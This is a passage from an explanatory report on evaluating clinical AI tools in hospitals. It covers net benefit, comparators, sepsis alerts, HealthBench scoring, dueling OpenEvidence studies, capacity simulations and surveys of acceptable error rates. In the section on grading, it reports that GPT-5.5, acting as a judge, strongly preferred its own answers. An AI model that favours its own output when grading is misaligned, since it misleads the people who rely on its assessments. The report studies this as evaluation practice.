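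The strongest objection concerns assistants that return free text, because a paragraph of advice has no predicted risk to compare with a threshold. Current research on more complex assistants does not help much. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and found that most still emphasise scores such as accuracy, AUROC and F1, with much less attention to safety or the effect on clinical work.

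An AI system's advice often ends in a recommendation, and clinicians can sort recommendations into actions. For a skin assistant, they could read each answer and record whether it would send the patient home or to a dermatologist. Comparing these actions with the true diagnoses gives the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. If the clinic would accept 19 needless appointments for each cancer found, its threshold for referral is a 5% chance of cancer. The assistant is then better than referring no one if more than 5% of the patients it refers have cancer, and better than referring everyone if fewer than 5% of those it sends home do. These comparisons hold for the clinic only if cancer is as common in the test cases as among its patients.

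Staff using a risk model can lower its threshold to miss fewer cases and see how many more false alarms result. If the system produces free text instead, they can only change its instructions and count the misses and false alarms again. When an assistant summarises a record or drafts a letter, there may be no single decision to which a threshold could apply. Net benefit can't assess that kind of use, so the hospital will have to look at what the errors are and whom they could hurt.

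## Choosing what to compare the system with

A clinical AI system is worth having only if patients do better with it than with whatever the hospital would otherwise use. That alternative is the comparator, and a developer can make a poor system look good by choosing a weak one. Net benefit compares a system with acting on every patient and with acting on none, but few hospitals do either. For example, before a hospital buys a model for ovarian tumours, its gynaecologists already decide whom to refer, perhaps with the help of an older score.

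### What each comparator can answer

| Comparator | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Would patients do better if the hospital introduced the system? | Would something cheaper do as well? |
| An average clinician | Does the system judge cases better than the staff who do so now? | Would those staff do better still with the system's help? |
| A leading clinician | How close is the system to the best human judgement? | Is it better than the care most patients get? |
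| An existing score or simple rule | Is the extra complexity worth paying for? | Does either of them help patients? |
| A rival system | Which of the two should the hospital buy? | Should it buy either? |

The choice of clinician to compare the system with matters a good deal. Suppose that, in the clinic with 20% prevalence, the ordinary clinicians flag 80% of the sick patients and clear 85% of the healthy ones, while the leading specialist manages 95% and 92%. At a 10% threshold, the ordinary clinicians' net benefit is 147 per 1,000 patients and the specialist's is 183. The invented system, with 90% sensitivity and specificity, scores 171. Its seller can therefore truthfully say that it outperforms clinicians, even though it is worse than the specialist.

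The clinic needs to know who its patients would see without the system. If the specialist has time for one typical patient in five, usual care scores 154, and replacing it with the system would raise the score to 171. The score would be slightly higher, at 173, if the specialist kept that fifth of the patients and the system handled the rest.

An existing score is often the hardest comparator to beat on value for money, because the hospital already has it. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians who read AI studies, recommends comparing a model both with current care and with simpler rules or models. Without the simpler comparison, a reader can't tell what the complex method adds. The head-to-head studies of ADNEX and the older RMI score made this kind of comparison.

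If a hospital has already decided to buy a system, the natural comparison is with a rival system, but the better of the two may still be useless. In Lynch's skin test, one language model narrowly beat the other, and an image-reading network from 2015 was far better than both.

### The same patients and the same information

If the system and its comparator are tested on different patients, the difference in their results may come from the patients. For example, dermatologists see many lesions that puzzled a family doctor. A system tested on routine photographs could have higher sensitivity than those dermatologists and still do worse on their cases.

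Information is harder to equalise. Many studies show a doctor and an AI system the same photograph or written case. This shows who reads that piece of evidence better, but not who would look after the patient better, because a doctor in a clinic would also ask the patient questions.

Asking the patient one question can settle whether to do a biopsy. Suppose that 60% of patients with a skin cancer say the lesion has recently changed, compared with 20% of patients with a harmless one. From the photograph alone, a dermatologist puts the risk of cancer at 10%, which is the threshold for a biopsy. If the patient reports a change, the odds triple and the risk rises to 25%. If not, the odds halve and the risk falls to about 5%. A dermatologist in the clinic can ask about changes, but one in a study who sees only the photograph has to decide with the risk still at 10%.

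Colleagues and follow-up visits matter in the same way. An unsure doctor can show the lesion to someone more experienced or ask the patient to come back in six weeks. A study that requires one immediate answer from one doctor removes both options and then counts the doctor's doubtful guesses as errors. Beating that doctor shows little about whether the system could replace the clinic's normal way of working. A study meant to support a claim about replacement should give each side what it would have in practice. The doctor should have the history, the examination and access to a colleague, and the system should have only the data the hospital would actually supply.

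Written cases also leave out part of the doctor's work, because somebody has already taken the history and decided which findings to include. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises a Stanford-Harvard report on the clinical AI studies of 2025. In several of them, language models matched or beat physicians on fixed cases. Performance fell when the models had to ask follow-up questions, cope with missing information or revise a decision as new details emerged. Those models are old by now, and newer ones may cope better, but fixed cases still don't test these skills.

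### Sepsis alerts: timing and the reference diagnosis

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a good case for comparing AI with a simple rule, because hospitals use both. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested its first version on all 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. *Diagnostic accuracy of a screening electronic alert tool for severe sepsis*, from 2014, tested a simple rule that flagged patients with general signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse, together with low blood pressure, low oxygen or a build-up of lactic acid.

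| | Epic's first model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or visits | 145,885 | 49,838 |
| Share with the condition | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Sensitivity | 14.7% (within a six-hour window) | 93.2% |
| Specificity | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 7.6% | 21.0% |

The rule appears to win by a huge distance, but these figures can't support that conclusion.

One difficulty is that an alert is useful only if it comes early enough for staff to act on it. Epic's alert appeared at some point in 2,253 of the 5,433 visits with sepsis (41%), but its sensitivity fell to 14.7% when the researchers allowed only a six-hour window. The median warning time was 0 minutes, so for a typical patient the alert arrived just as the sepsis began by the study's definition, when the doctors may already have suspected it.

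The sensitivity may be lower than 14.7%. The published percentages fit the counts if the researchers counted about 1,700 septic patients whose alert fell outside the window as false alarms rather than misses. If those patients count as misses, the sensitivity is about 10%. A system and its comparator therefore need the same window and the same rule for counting alerts that fall outside it.

The reference diagnosis, the method for deciding who really had the condition, differed even more. In the Epic study, a patient had sepsis if a score for organ failure rose by two points and staff had ordered a blood culture and antibiotics. In the study of the simple rule, emergency or critical care physicians identified only 222 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock, probably the most obvious cases. The physicians also based their diagnoses partly on the signs that the rule uses, which almost guaranteed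 a high level of agreement.

To compare the two alerts fairly, a hospital could run both silently on the same visits and set them to produce the same number of alerts a day. It would then count how many septic patients each alert flagged in time, using a single definition of sepsis that neither alert had influenced.

Such a test still wouldn't show which alert saves more lives, because staff may respond faster to a rule they understand, or ignore a model that has given too many false alarms. To find out, researchers have to compare what happens to patients under each alert. Instead, they often compare an alert with no alert. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies of deaths and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced an alert system (risk ratio 0.81, 95% CI 0.71 to 0.91). That is encouraging for a hospital without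 any alert. A hospital that already has a simple one can't use the result to justify buying Epic's, since the simple alert may already provide all of the benefit.

Researchers can also make a model look better by comparing it with a simple rule chosen to do badly. Murray and colleagues examine a 2025 study called OVISS, which trained a model on more than 14,000 patients with septic shock to decide when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure. The study estimated from past records that the odds of death would have been 19% lower if doctors had followed the model. It also tested three simple rules, each with its own trigger for starting vasopressin: lactate (a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues) above 4 mmol/L, a dose of the standard drug norepinephrine above 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and blood pressure that was still low 12 hours after the shock began.

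Murray and colleagues object that these rules are not clinically relevant. Guidelines and other evidence favour an earlier start, so Murray and colleagues suggest rules that start the drug at a lactate of 2, a norepinephrine dose of 0.25, or six hours. The objection seems right, because a model can beat rules that start a drug late simply by starting it earlier, and the hospital could get that improvement by changing a number in its protocol.

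### Pairing the results and fixing a margin

When two methods have judged the same patients, the analysis should keep each patient's two results together. Suppose the invented system finds 180 of the 200 sick patients in the first clinic and a simple rule finds 170, a difference in sensitivity of 5 percentage points. If the researchers treat these as results from two unrelated groups, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1.5 to 11.5 points, so the rule might be better.

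But both methods gave the same answer for most patients, so the difference between them comes only from the patients on whom they disagreed. Suppose the system found 15 patients whom the rule missed, and the rule found 5 whom the system missed. A paired analysis gives an interval from about 0.7 to 9.3 points, so the same data now favour the system. The clinicians on the committee can also look up these 20 patients to see what sort of case each method misses, which is often more useful than the interval.

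Pairing doesn't help if researchers use the wrong unit of analysis. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on 92 experts to list common mistakes in testing AI on videos of operations. One is to treat every frame as independent, although frames from the same operation resemble each other. This understates the uncertainty and can change which system ranks first. Another is to average over all frames, which can hide poor results in the most difficult phases of the operation. Photographs raise the same problem of independence, since ten pictures of one mole are evidence about only one patient.

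Some sellers claim only that their system is "no worse than" a clinician, perhaps because it is cheaper or faster. A study can't prove that two methods are equal, so the claim needs a margin, which is the largest loss of performance the hospital would accept. Suppose a clinician finds 184 of 200 sick patients and the system finds 180. The clinician alone found 12 of these patients, and the system alone found 8. The system's detection rate is 2 percentage points lower than the clinician's, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.4 points lower to 2.4 points higher.

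The difference is not statistically significant, but that alone doesn't show that the system is as good as the clinician. The true loss could be 6.4 points, so the study shows this if the margin is 7 points but not if it is 5. Researchers should write down the margin before they collect the data, because anyone who chooses it after seeing the interval can also choose the conclusion.

The exchange rate between misses and false alarms can help to set the largest acceptable loss. In this clinic, a loss of 5 points means 10 more missed patients per 1,000. At a 10% threshold, those 10 misses are as bad as 90 false alarms, so the clinic should accept the loss only if the system spares at least 90 healthy patients a false alarm or provides another benefit of similar value. How much better than clinicians a system should be depends partly on what patients and staff will accept.

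### How benchmark tests for assistants are scored

Hospitals rarely get a comparison involving patients for assistants built on language models. Developers mostly report results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or cases. Older benchmarks, such as the widely used MedQA, consist of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and the score is the share of correct answers.

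Exam scores are easy to understand but can reflect something other than medical reasoning. Handler describes an experiment in which researchers changed the options so that the correct answer became "none of the other answers". Leading models' accuracy fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third. This suggests that part of the original score came from recognising familiar answers, though it doesn't prove that the models had been guessing, because rejecting every option may be harder than recognising the right one.

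HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, instead uses 5,000 conversations, some with members of the public and some with clinicians. As Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* explains, the developers produced them partly with AI and partly through people who tried to find difficult cases. The assistant writes the next reply, and another language model, GPT-4.1, grades it against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should or shouldn't contain. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese test of the same type, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

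Each criterion is worth a number of points, which is negative for harmful content. The score is the total earned divided by the highest possible total. In an invented example, four desirable items are worth 10, 8, 7 and 5 points, and a dangerously wrong dose loses 8. An answer with all four items and the wrong dose earns 22 of 30 points, or 73%, which is higher than the 57% earned by a shorter answer with only the 10-point and 7-point items and no mistake.

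A score of 60 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the answers were safe or that 40% were wrong. To judge how often the answers were safe, a committee would need the share that broke a safety criterion.

HealthBench Professional is a newer test written for clinicians' questions. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), it has 525 cases, each with its own rubric. The scores below are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and are on a scale from 0 to 100.

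| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (especially difficult cases) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (the most widely agreed criteria) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is close to a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models, meaning the remaining differences between them are mostly due to chance. It recommends the Professional version for measuring further progress, and the table supports this. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the score rose by about 13 points on the Professional test and by less than 2 on the original.

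The scores are adjusted for length because a long answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On the Professional test, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its raw score of 68.2 became 64.7. The adjustment is sensible, but the size of the penalty affects how a terse model ranks against a wordy one.

Results also depend on how the test is run. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026 and revised Astra's HealthBench figures on 22 September because of a misconfiguration. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a disclaimer in the company's launch post that the scores there "are the maximum at any effort", so a hospital that runs the model on a faster, cheaper setting may get worse answers. In an earlier chart, OpenAI scored the thinking version of GPT-5 at 67.2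 on the original HealthBench, well above Astra's unadjusted 56.9. Astra is a much stronger model, so the drop probably reflects shorter answers or different test settings. Scores from different documents therefore shouldn't go in the same table.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Most benchmarks supply the relevant facts in a few paragraphs. A real record may contain hundreds of pages, with the important result on one and a contradictory note on another. Handler cites a 2025 *JAMA* review of more than 500 studies of medical AI. Of those studies, nearly half tested models on exam-style questions, only 5% used real patient data, and very few checked whether a model detected its own uncertainty.

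Newer tests come closer to clinical work. PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* also describes, gives an assistant 100 tasks in electronic health records across 21 specialties. Software verifies some of the test's 670 checkpoints by examining what the assistant did to the record. This is a clear improvement over grading prose, but there are only about five tasks per specialty.

HealthBench also leaves out local practice. Physicians wrote it in English for a global audience, and *ClinConsensus* points out that it doesn't cover Chinese guidelines. Any hospital has a milder version of this problem, since an answer that suits American practice may recommend a drug the hospital doesn't stock or a referral route that doesn't exist there.

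Comparing assistants with doctors on these tests also puts the doctors at a disadvantage, because language models routinely write long chat replies to strangers and doctors rarely do. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* covered one such comparison, on the original HealthBench. The doctors lost marks there for leaving out points that they might have covered in conversation.

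### Two studies that ranked the same tools in opposite order

OpenEvidence is a specialised assistant that answers doctors' questions with references to the medical literature. In June 2026, two groups of researchers came to opposite conclusions about it. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute.

A group at NYU Langone, led by Eric Oermann, found that three general-purpose models beat both OpenEvidence and its competitor UpToDate Expert AI on all three tests it ran. The first two tests used 500 questions from HealthBench and MedQA, and three AI models graded the answers. The third used 100 questions based on doctors' real queries, and three physicians from a panel of twelve graded each answer without knowing which tool had written it.

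Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They used 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June, with details changed to protect privacy. The graders were 149 practising physicians from 36 American states, who each received questions from their own specialty. They compared two unlabelled answers side by side and chose the better one on five criteria, with ties allowed. In the main analysis, they saw only the text of the answers, without the citation lists.

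The table gives each tool's "win difference", the percentage of comparisons that it won minus the percentage that it lost.

| | OpenEvidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | +24.7 | −1.5 | −2.1 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | −13.7 | +3.5 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | −14.1 | −2.7 | −22.1 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | −8.6 | +0.5 | −18.0 |
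| Completeness | +30.9 | −3.8 | +3.1 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence had a stake in the outcome. The company helped to plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers is affiliated with it, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which tool was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the survey. About half of those who completed it had an OpenEvidence account. The tool led on factual accuracy in both groups, by 34 points among account holders and 23 points among the others, so familiarity may have increased its overall lead.

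Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini either. Its answers were about as long as theirs, and it won on accuracy even when its answer was shorter. Length may explain its lead over GPT-5.5, whose answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. In the few where GPT-5.5's answer was longer, its deficit on accuracy disappeared.

The ratings are informed impressions and could be wrong about accuracy, because the graders may not have checked the answers closely. They spent a median of 127 seconds on each comparison, which is not long to read two detailed answers and judge them on five criteria. OpenEvidence's biggest lead was for the quality of its sources, but the graders in the main analysis couldn't see the citations and had to judge from the guidelines and studies mentioned in the text.

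Feng and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results conflict with the NYU study's. The NYU group took its real questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, and doctors may ask ChatGPT different things. Its twelve graders came from one institution, were not known to be matched to the question topics, and scored each answer separately on a four-point scale. General models' answers also depend heavily on the instructions they are given, and Feng and colleagues gave them few.

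The grading method probably explains the different results better than the source of the questions does. A rubric gives points for items its writers thought of in advance, whereas a specialist comparing two answers can prefer the one that is easier to act on. Feng and colleagues also had specialists compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence came first again, with a smaller lead of 14 points on accuracy. The NYU group had used questions from the same benchmark and found the general models ahead. The model versions had changed in the meantime, but that difference looks less important.

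The choice of grader also matters. Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers. The models mostly agreed with the specialists about the best tool but not about the order of the rest. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones, average agreement with the specialists was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers, especially on accuracy. Pooling the three judges didn't help, as agreement was then −0.07. The NYU group's benchmark results relied on a panel of AI models. A reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* wrote that the study had "fundamental flaws", but conceded that general models may well score highly on standard tests.

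OpenEvidence also accused the NYU researchers of failing to disclose a conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to its software to build their own product. Oermann replied that they had disclosed their interests as the journal required. Two outside experts Spichak interviewed, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, thought the 100 real questions were the most convincing part of the NYU study.

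For a hospital whose doctors want quick answers to specialist questions, Feng and colleagues' design is closer to the decision the hospital has to make, despite the study's funding. But it only compares the tools with each other. A win difference of 25 points doesn't show how many of OpenEvidence's answers were wrong, and the best of four tools could still be wrong too often. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5 with stronger models, so the ranking may already have changed.

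### Unsafe steps behind correct diagnoses

Tests that score only the final answer can miss harm done earlier in a case. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 cases in stages. The cases were 96 heart patients at a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 heart patients in an American database, and 108 written cases from several specialties. At each stage, the AI system saw only the results clinicians could have had by then and had to decide on tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home. It never saw the doctors' opinions or plans.

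A language model that was given the patient's final diagnosis rated each decision for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), based on the evidence available at the time. Clinicians independently rated a sample of the cases, and the researchers used those ratings to correct the model's rates. This correction mattered because the model's ratings differed from the clinicians' more on harm than on anything else.

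Among the Chinese hospital cases that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55% included at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The figure was 76% for the American patients and 40% for the written cases. Most of the failures were urgent actions the system left out or conclusions it reached too soon. For example, a system might name the right heart condition at discharge after failing to recommend a drug against blood clots on the first day. The systems with the best final diagnoses did not always make the safest decisions.

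A case counts towards these percentages if even one decision in it was unsafe, and the Chinese cases had nearly five decision points on average. Only the tests on Chinese cases included a recent leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Privacy rules restricted the American data to smaller models that the researchers could run themselves, so the 76% is a poor guide to what a hospital would get from the best systems today. The harm was also potential, since nobody carried out the recommendations. Doctors leave out urgent treatments too, so a hospital would need to audit its doctors' decisions in the same way to find out whether the systems are more dangerous than usual care.

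The results show that a diagnostic score is the wrong measure for an assistant that advises on treatment during a hospital stay. The score is much better suited to an assistant that only suggests diagnoses for a doctor to consider.

### The case for benchmark tests

Benchmark tests are still worth using, partly because better evidence takes much more work to gather. OpenEvidence contacted 12,000 physicians to get 149 completed surveys, and the results applied to the versions of four tools available in one month. HealthBench can grade a new model as soon as it appears. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* provides free code to run the whole test with a single command, so a hospital with some technical staff can check a seller's figure or repeat the test on the exact settings it plans to use.

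A repeatable test also gives every system the same questions and rubric, unlike developers' demonstrations or colleagues' anecdotes. OpenAI reports that gains on HealthBench Professional have predicted gains on other tests that the company keeps private, which suggests that the score measures something more general than skill at one set of questions. This evidence is internal to the company, but outsiders could run the same check with their own private questions.

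Benchmarks are most useful for ruling systems out. In OpenAI's earlier chart, GPT-4o scored 32 on the original HealthBench and o3 scored 60. On the hard version, GPT-4o scored 0 and o3 scored 32. Neither the grader nor answer length could account for gaps that large. If an assistant does badly when someone has already gathered and organized the facts, it is unlikely to do well when it has to find them in a patient's record. A high score is much weaker evidence that an assistant will do well, because the assistant may still fail at parts of the job that the test leaves out.

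This holds only when the test resembles the task. The 2015 network that did best in Lynch's skin comparison couldn't answer any HealthBench questions, so a hospital that used HealthBench to choose a system for reading skin photographs would have rejected the best candidate. For a general clinical assistant, a committee could reasonably use a benchmark to cut ten products to three. It shouldn't choose among those three based on a gap of two or three points, which may come from the length penalty or the effort setting. The hospital's specialists could instead compare the three assistants' answers to a hundred questions that its doctors have asked, and mark every answer that would have led to harm.

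## Setting the minimum performance for a particular clinic

Before looking at any AI tools, a hospital should write down how well one would have to perform in its particular clinic, since even the best product available may be unfit for that clinic. This document, called a target product profile, states the minimum and ideal performance needed in a given setting. Developers of drugs and diagnostic tests already use such profiles, and *Designing Clinically Useful AI* (Parsa, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) adapts them to clinical AI. The paper's requirements apply to the software together with the staff and tests that follow up its flags, because even an excellent tool is useless if nobody has time to act on what it flags.

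### Stanford's profile for heart screening

One example is hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. Early diagnosis changes treatment a great deal, but usual care misses many patients. Some AI tools can pick out likely cases from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, with an AUROC above 0.95. But confirming the disease takes imaging and a heart specialist, and many hospitals are short of both.

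Parsa and colleagues first mapped the current pathway at Stanford Health Care, a group of hospitals in California. A primary care doctor suspects the disease and refers the patient to a triage service. Triage sends patients who still seem likely to have the disease to a specialist clinic, which makes the diagnosis. In the new pathway, an AI tool does the initial flagging. A patient with the disease can drop out of either pathway in four ways: nobody flags them, triage has no free appointment, triage wrongly rules them out, or the specialist clinic is full.

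The researchers then accounted for capacity by entering the actual number of weekly appointments at triage and the specialist clinic into APLUS, a simulation program. It moves imaginary patients through the pathway and stops them wherever no appointment is left.

They then put a value on each outcome, in this case the yearly risk of dying from the disease. This was 0.5% for patients with the disease who were treated, up to 5% for those who remained undiagnosed, and zero for healthy people. The tool's false alarms could use up appointments, but the researchers assumed that the specialist clinic would never diagnose a healthy person by mistake.

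Finally, they ran the simulation for many pairs of sensitivity (about 50% to 97.5%) and specificity (about 80% to 99%). For each pair, they compared deaths from the disease with deaths under the present system of referral. They plotted the results on a coloured grid and drew a line where the number of deaths was unchanged, which separates the pairs that would reduce deaths from those that would increase them.

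At current capacity, tools reduced deaths only if their specificity was about 92.5% or higher. With 50% more appointments at both stages, a specificity of about 85% was enough.

### How false alarms crowd out patients

A screening tool can increase deaths even when its false alarms do no direct harm. The invented system with 90% sensitivity and specificity shows how. In the clinic with 2% prevalence, it flags 116 of every 1,000 patients, and 18 of those flagged have the condition. If the specialists can see only 58 of the flagged patients, take them in order of arrival and always reach the right diagnosis, they find half of the 18 flagged cases, which is 9 of the 20 cases among the 1,000 patients.

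Suppose also that, without the system, the clinic's doctors refer 40 patients, of whom 12 have the condition, and the specialists see them all. The doctors' sensitivity is only 60%, but if the system's flags replaced their referrals, the specialists would see three fewer cases. At a 5% threshold, net benefit is still higher for the system than for the doctors (12.8 versus 10.5 per 1,000 patients), because the measure doesn't account for appointments.

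A small hospital can do this calculation in a spreadsheet. When there are more flags than appointments, the number of cases found is

cases found = true positives × appointments / flags

The table applies it to several possible systems. Figures in bold beat the doctors' 12 cases.

| Specificity | 58 appointments, sensitivity 70% | 58 appointments, sensitivity 80% | 58 appointments, sensitivity 90% | 87 appointments, sensitivity 70% | 87 appointments, sensitivity 80% | 87 appointments, sensitivity 90% |
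|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 7.3 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 10.9 | **12.2** | **13.5** |
| 95% | **12.9** | **14.3** | **15.6** | **14.0** | **16.0** | **18.0** |
| 97% | **14.0** | **16.0** | **18.0** | **14.0** | **16.0** | **18.0** |

With 58 appointments, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. At 90% specificity, raising sensitivity from 70% to 90% adds fewer than two cases to those found, while raising specificity from 90% to 95% adds at least five. Below a specificity of about 92%, even a system that flagged every sick patient would find fewer cases than the doctors do. With 87 appointments, that limit falls to about 87%. The numbers here are invented, so these limits are close to Stanford's only by coincidence, but the mechanism is the same.

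The spreadsheet's estimate is a little optimistic because real flags arrive unevenly. Some appointments go unused in quiet weeks, and some flagged patients go without one in busy weeks. A simulation like Stanford's can account for this, and Parsa and colleagues have published their code.

### Whether any threshold works

Parsa and colleagues also used the grid to judge two simulated models. A model that gives a score appears on the grid as a curve, with one point for each threshold. At present capacity, most but not all of the curve for the model with an AUROC of 0.95 lay in the region where patients gain. The model with an AUROC of 0.85 had no threshold that helped patients.

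A rough calculation shows why. If the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, and each model's threshold is set to give 92.5% specificity, the better model finds about 81% of the sick patients and the weaker one about 51%. Lowering the weaker model's threshold would find more of them but give the clinic a large number of false alarms.

The comparison used Stanford's present capacity, so 0.85 isn't necessarily too low for other hospitals. A hospital with more appointments or poorer referrals might benefit from the weaker model.

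### What would change the answer

The mortality figures probably have little effect on the minimum specificity, although they look like the weakest part of the simulation, especially the 5% for undiagnosed patients, which is an upper limit. If every undiagnosed patient has a 5% annual risk of death and every treated patient 0.5%, each extra diagnosis prevents 0.045 deaths a year. If the true risk without a diagnosis were only 1%, it would prevent 0.005. In both cases, a tool reduces deaths if it leads to more diagnoses than the present system. The mortality figures therefore mainly determine how large the reduction is and whether it justifies the cost.

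This reasoning fails if doctors mostly refer people with symptoms, whose disease may be more dangerous than the silent cases that an ECG picks up. In that case, a false alarm that takes an appointment from a referred patient does more harm than one extra diagnosis does good, so the minimum specificity should be higher. It should also be higher if the hospital counts the worry and cost of needless scans, which the Stanford simulation left out.

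The minimum also depends on the quality of present care. If the doctors in the invented clinic found 8 cases instead of 12, the system would find more cases than they do even with 58 appointments. A hospital that adopted Stanford's 92.5% would be assuming that its referral habits and staffing match Stanford's.

A hospital whose tools all fall short can hire staff or add a second test. Suppose patients flagged by the invented system get a heart ultrasound, which is read by a program with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If the two programs' errors are independent, the combined sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Both programs would flag only 2% of healthy patients (0.10 × 0.20), so the combined specificity is 98%. The 58 appointments would then be more than enough, and the clinic would find about 17 of the 20 cases. But it would need 116 ultrasounds per 1,000 patients. The errors may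 also overlap, because a heart thickened by high blood pressure could cause errors in both programs.

Other uses have other bottlenecks. Parsa and colleagues mention colonoscopy appointments for a tool that screens for colon cancer. For one that predicts which patients will need intensive care, they list beds, nurses and the chance that clinicians respond to the alert. For an assistant that drafts letters, the bottleneck is probably clinicians' time to check the drafts.

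### What doctors and the public will accept

The simulation can show where patients start to benefit, but not how large a benefit the hospital should require. Researchers have asked several groups what they would accept, and most want AI to do better than people.

For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues posted a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 adults in Sweden. Of these, 45% of the physicians and 31% of the adults replied. Respondents read how well humans performed three tasks, then said how many cases an AI system could be allowed to miss or refer needlessly. In the chest pain task, a nurse referred 84 of 100 people with an emergency. Physicians wanted the system to refer at least 95, and the public wanted all 100. The nurse also referred 66 of 100 people who didn't need referral, and both groups wanted the system to refer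 no more than 50. Answers on sore throats and on finding heart attacks in ECGs followed a similar pattern.

The respondents apparently set the two limits separately, so they never had to say how many needless referrals they would accept to catch one more emergency. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson calls on developers, medical staff and patients to discuss that balance openly. The physicians' demand is at least coherent. On the bell-curve assumption used above, the nurse's results correspond to an AUROC of about 0.66 and the physicians' minimum to about 0.88.

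The public's demand is fundamentally different because no study could show that a system meets it. Even if a system caught all 300 emergencies in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as 1%.

Doctors' answers aren't always consistent either. *Radiologists’ Expectations of Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer Imaging* (Chu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) reports a late-2020 survey of 161 radiologists about software that looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans. The most popular minimum sensitivity was 95%, chosen by 34%, followed by 90%, chosen by 29%. But when asked directly, 57% said a system that found 90% of cancers would be useful, and only 29% said so of one that found 85%.

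Most of these radiologists would tolerate only a few false alarms, yet the system they ranked highest had 99% sensitivity and only 75% specificity. More approved of a system with 5 false alarms per 100 healthy patients (86%) than of one with none (73%). Some may have suspected that a system without false alarms was missing cancers, or the question may have confused them. The sample was also self-selected, since the researchers recruited through a radiology website, its mailing list and social media.

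Radiologists find between 74% and 96% of these cancers in published studies, which means many respondents were asking for more than radiologists achieve. Chu and colleagues think a tool that fell short of the stated minimum could probably still improve radiologists' work. If a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers and a tool with 85% sensitivity, which most respondents would have called useless, finds half of the other 20, together they find 90.

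The error rate dermatologists want from an AI tool depends on who will use it. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 122 Australian dermatologists and trainees, a response rate of 16%. For a tool that helps dermatologists to diagnose, 52% wanted an error rate no higher than the best dermatologist's. For melanoma screening by staff who aren't specialists, 38% wanted this, and 32% would have accepted the error rate of an average or even the worst dermatologist.

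This makes sense if the respondents were thinking about what the tool would add. A mediocre second opinion may help a nurse working alone a lot but adds little for an expert. Better access to screening was also one of the benefits respondents most often expected from AI. However, a dermatologist can overrule a bad suggestion more easily than a nurse can, which is a reason to expect the opposite answer.

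People who work alongside AI may be stricter with it as well. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* describes an informal poll at a Danish radiology department, where 44 staff members, including secretaries, said what error rate they would accept in reports on knee arthritis. The average answer was 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

These surveys measure attitudes to imaginary systems, and low response rates may have left out people with weaker opinions. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 studies based on interviews, focus groups and observation. All the groups wanted high accuracy but disagreed about the minimum, and the studies included too few patients and healthcare leaders. A hospital writing a profile could ask its own patients, and it should show them the trade-off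 instead of asking for two separate limits.

### Asking more of software than of people

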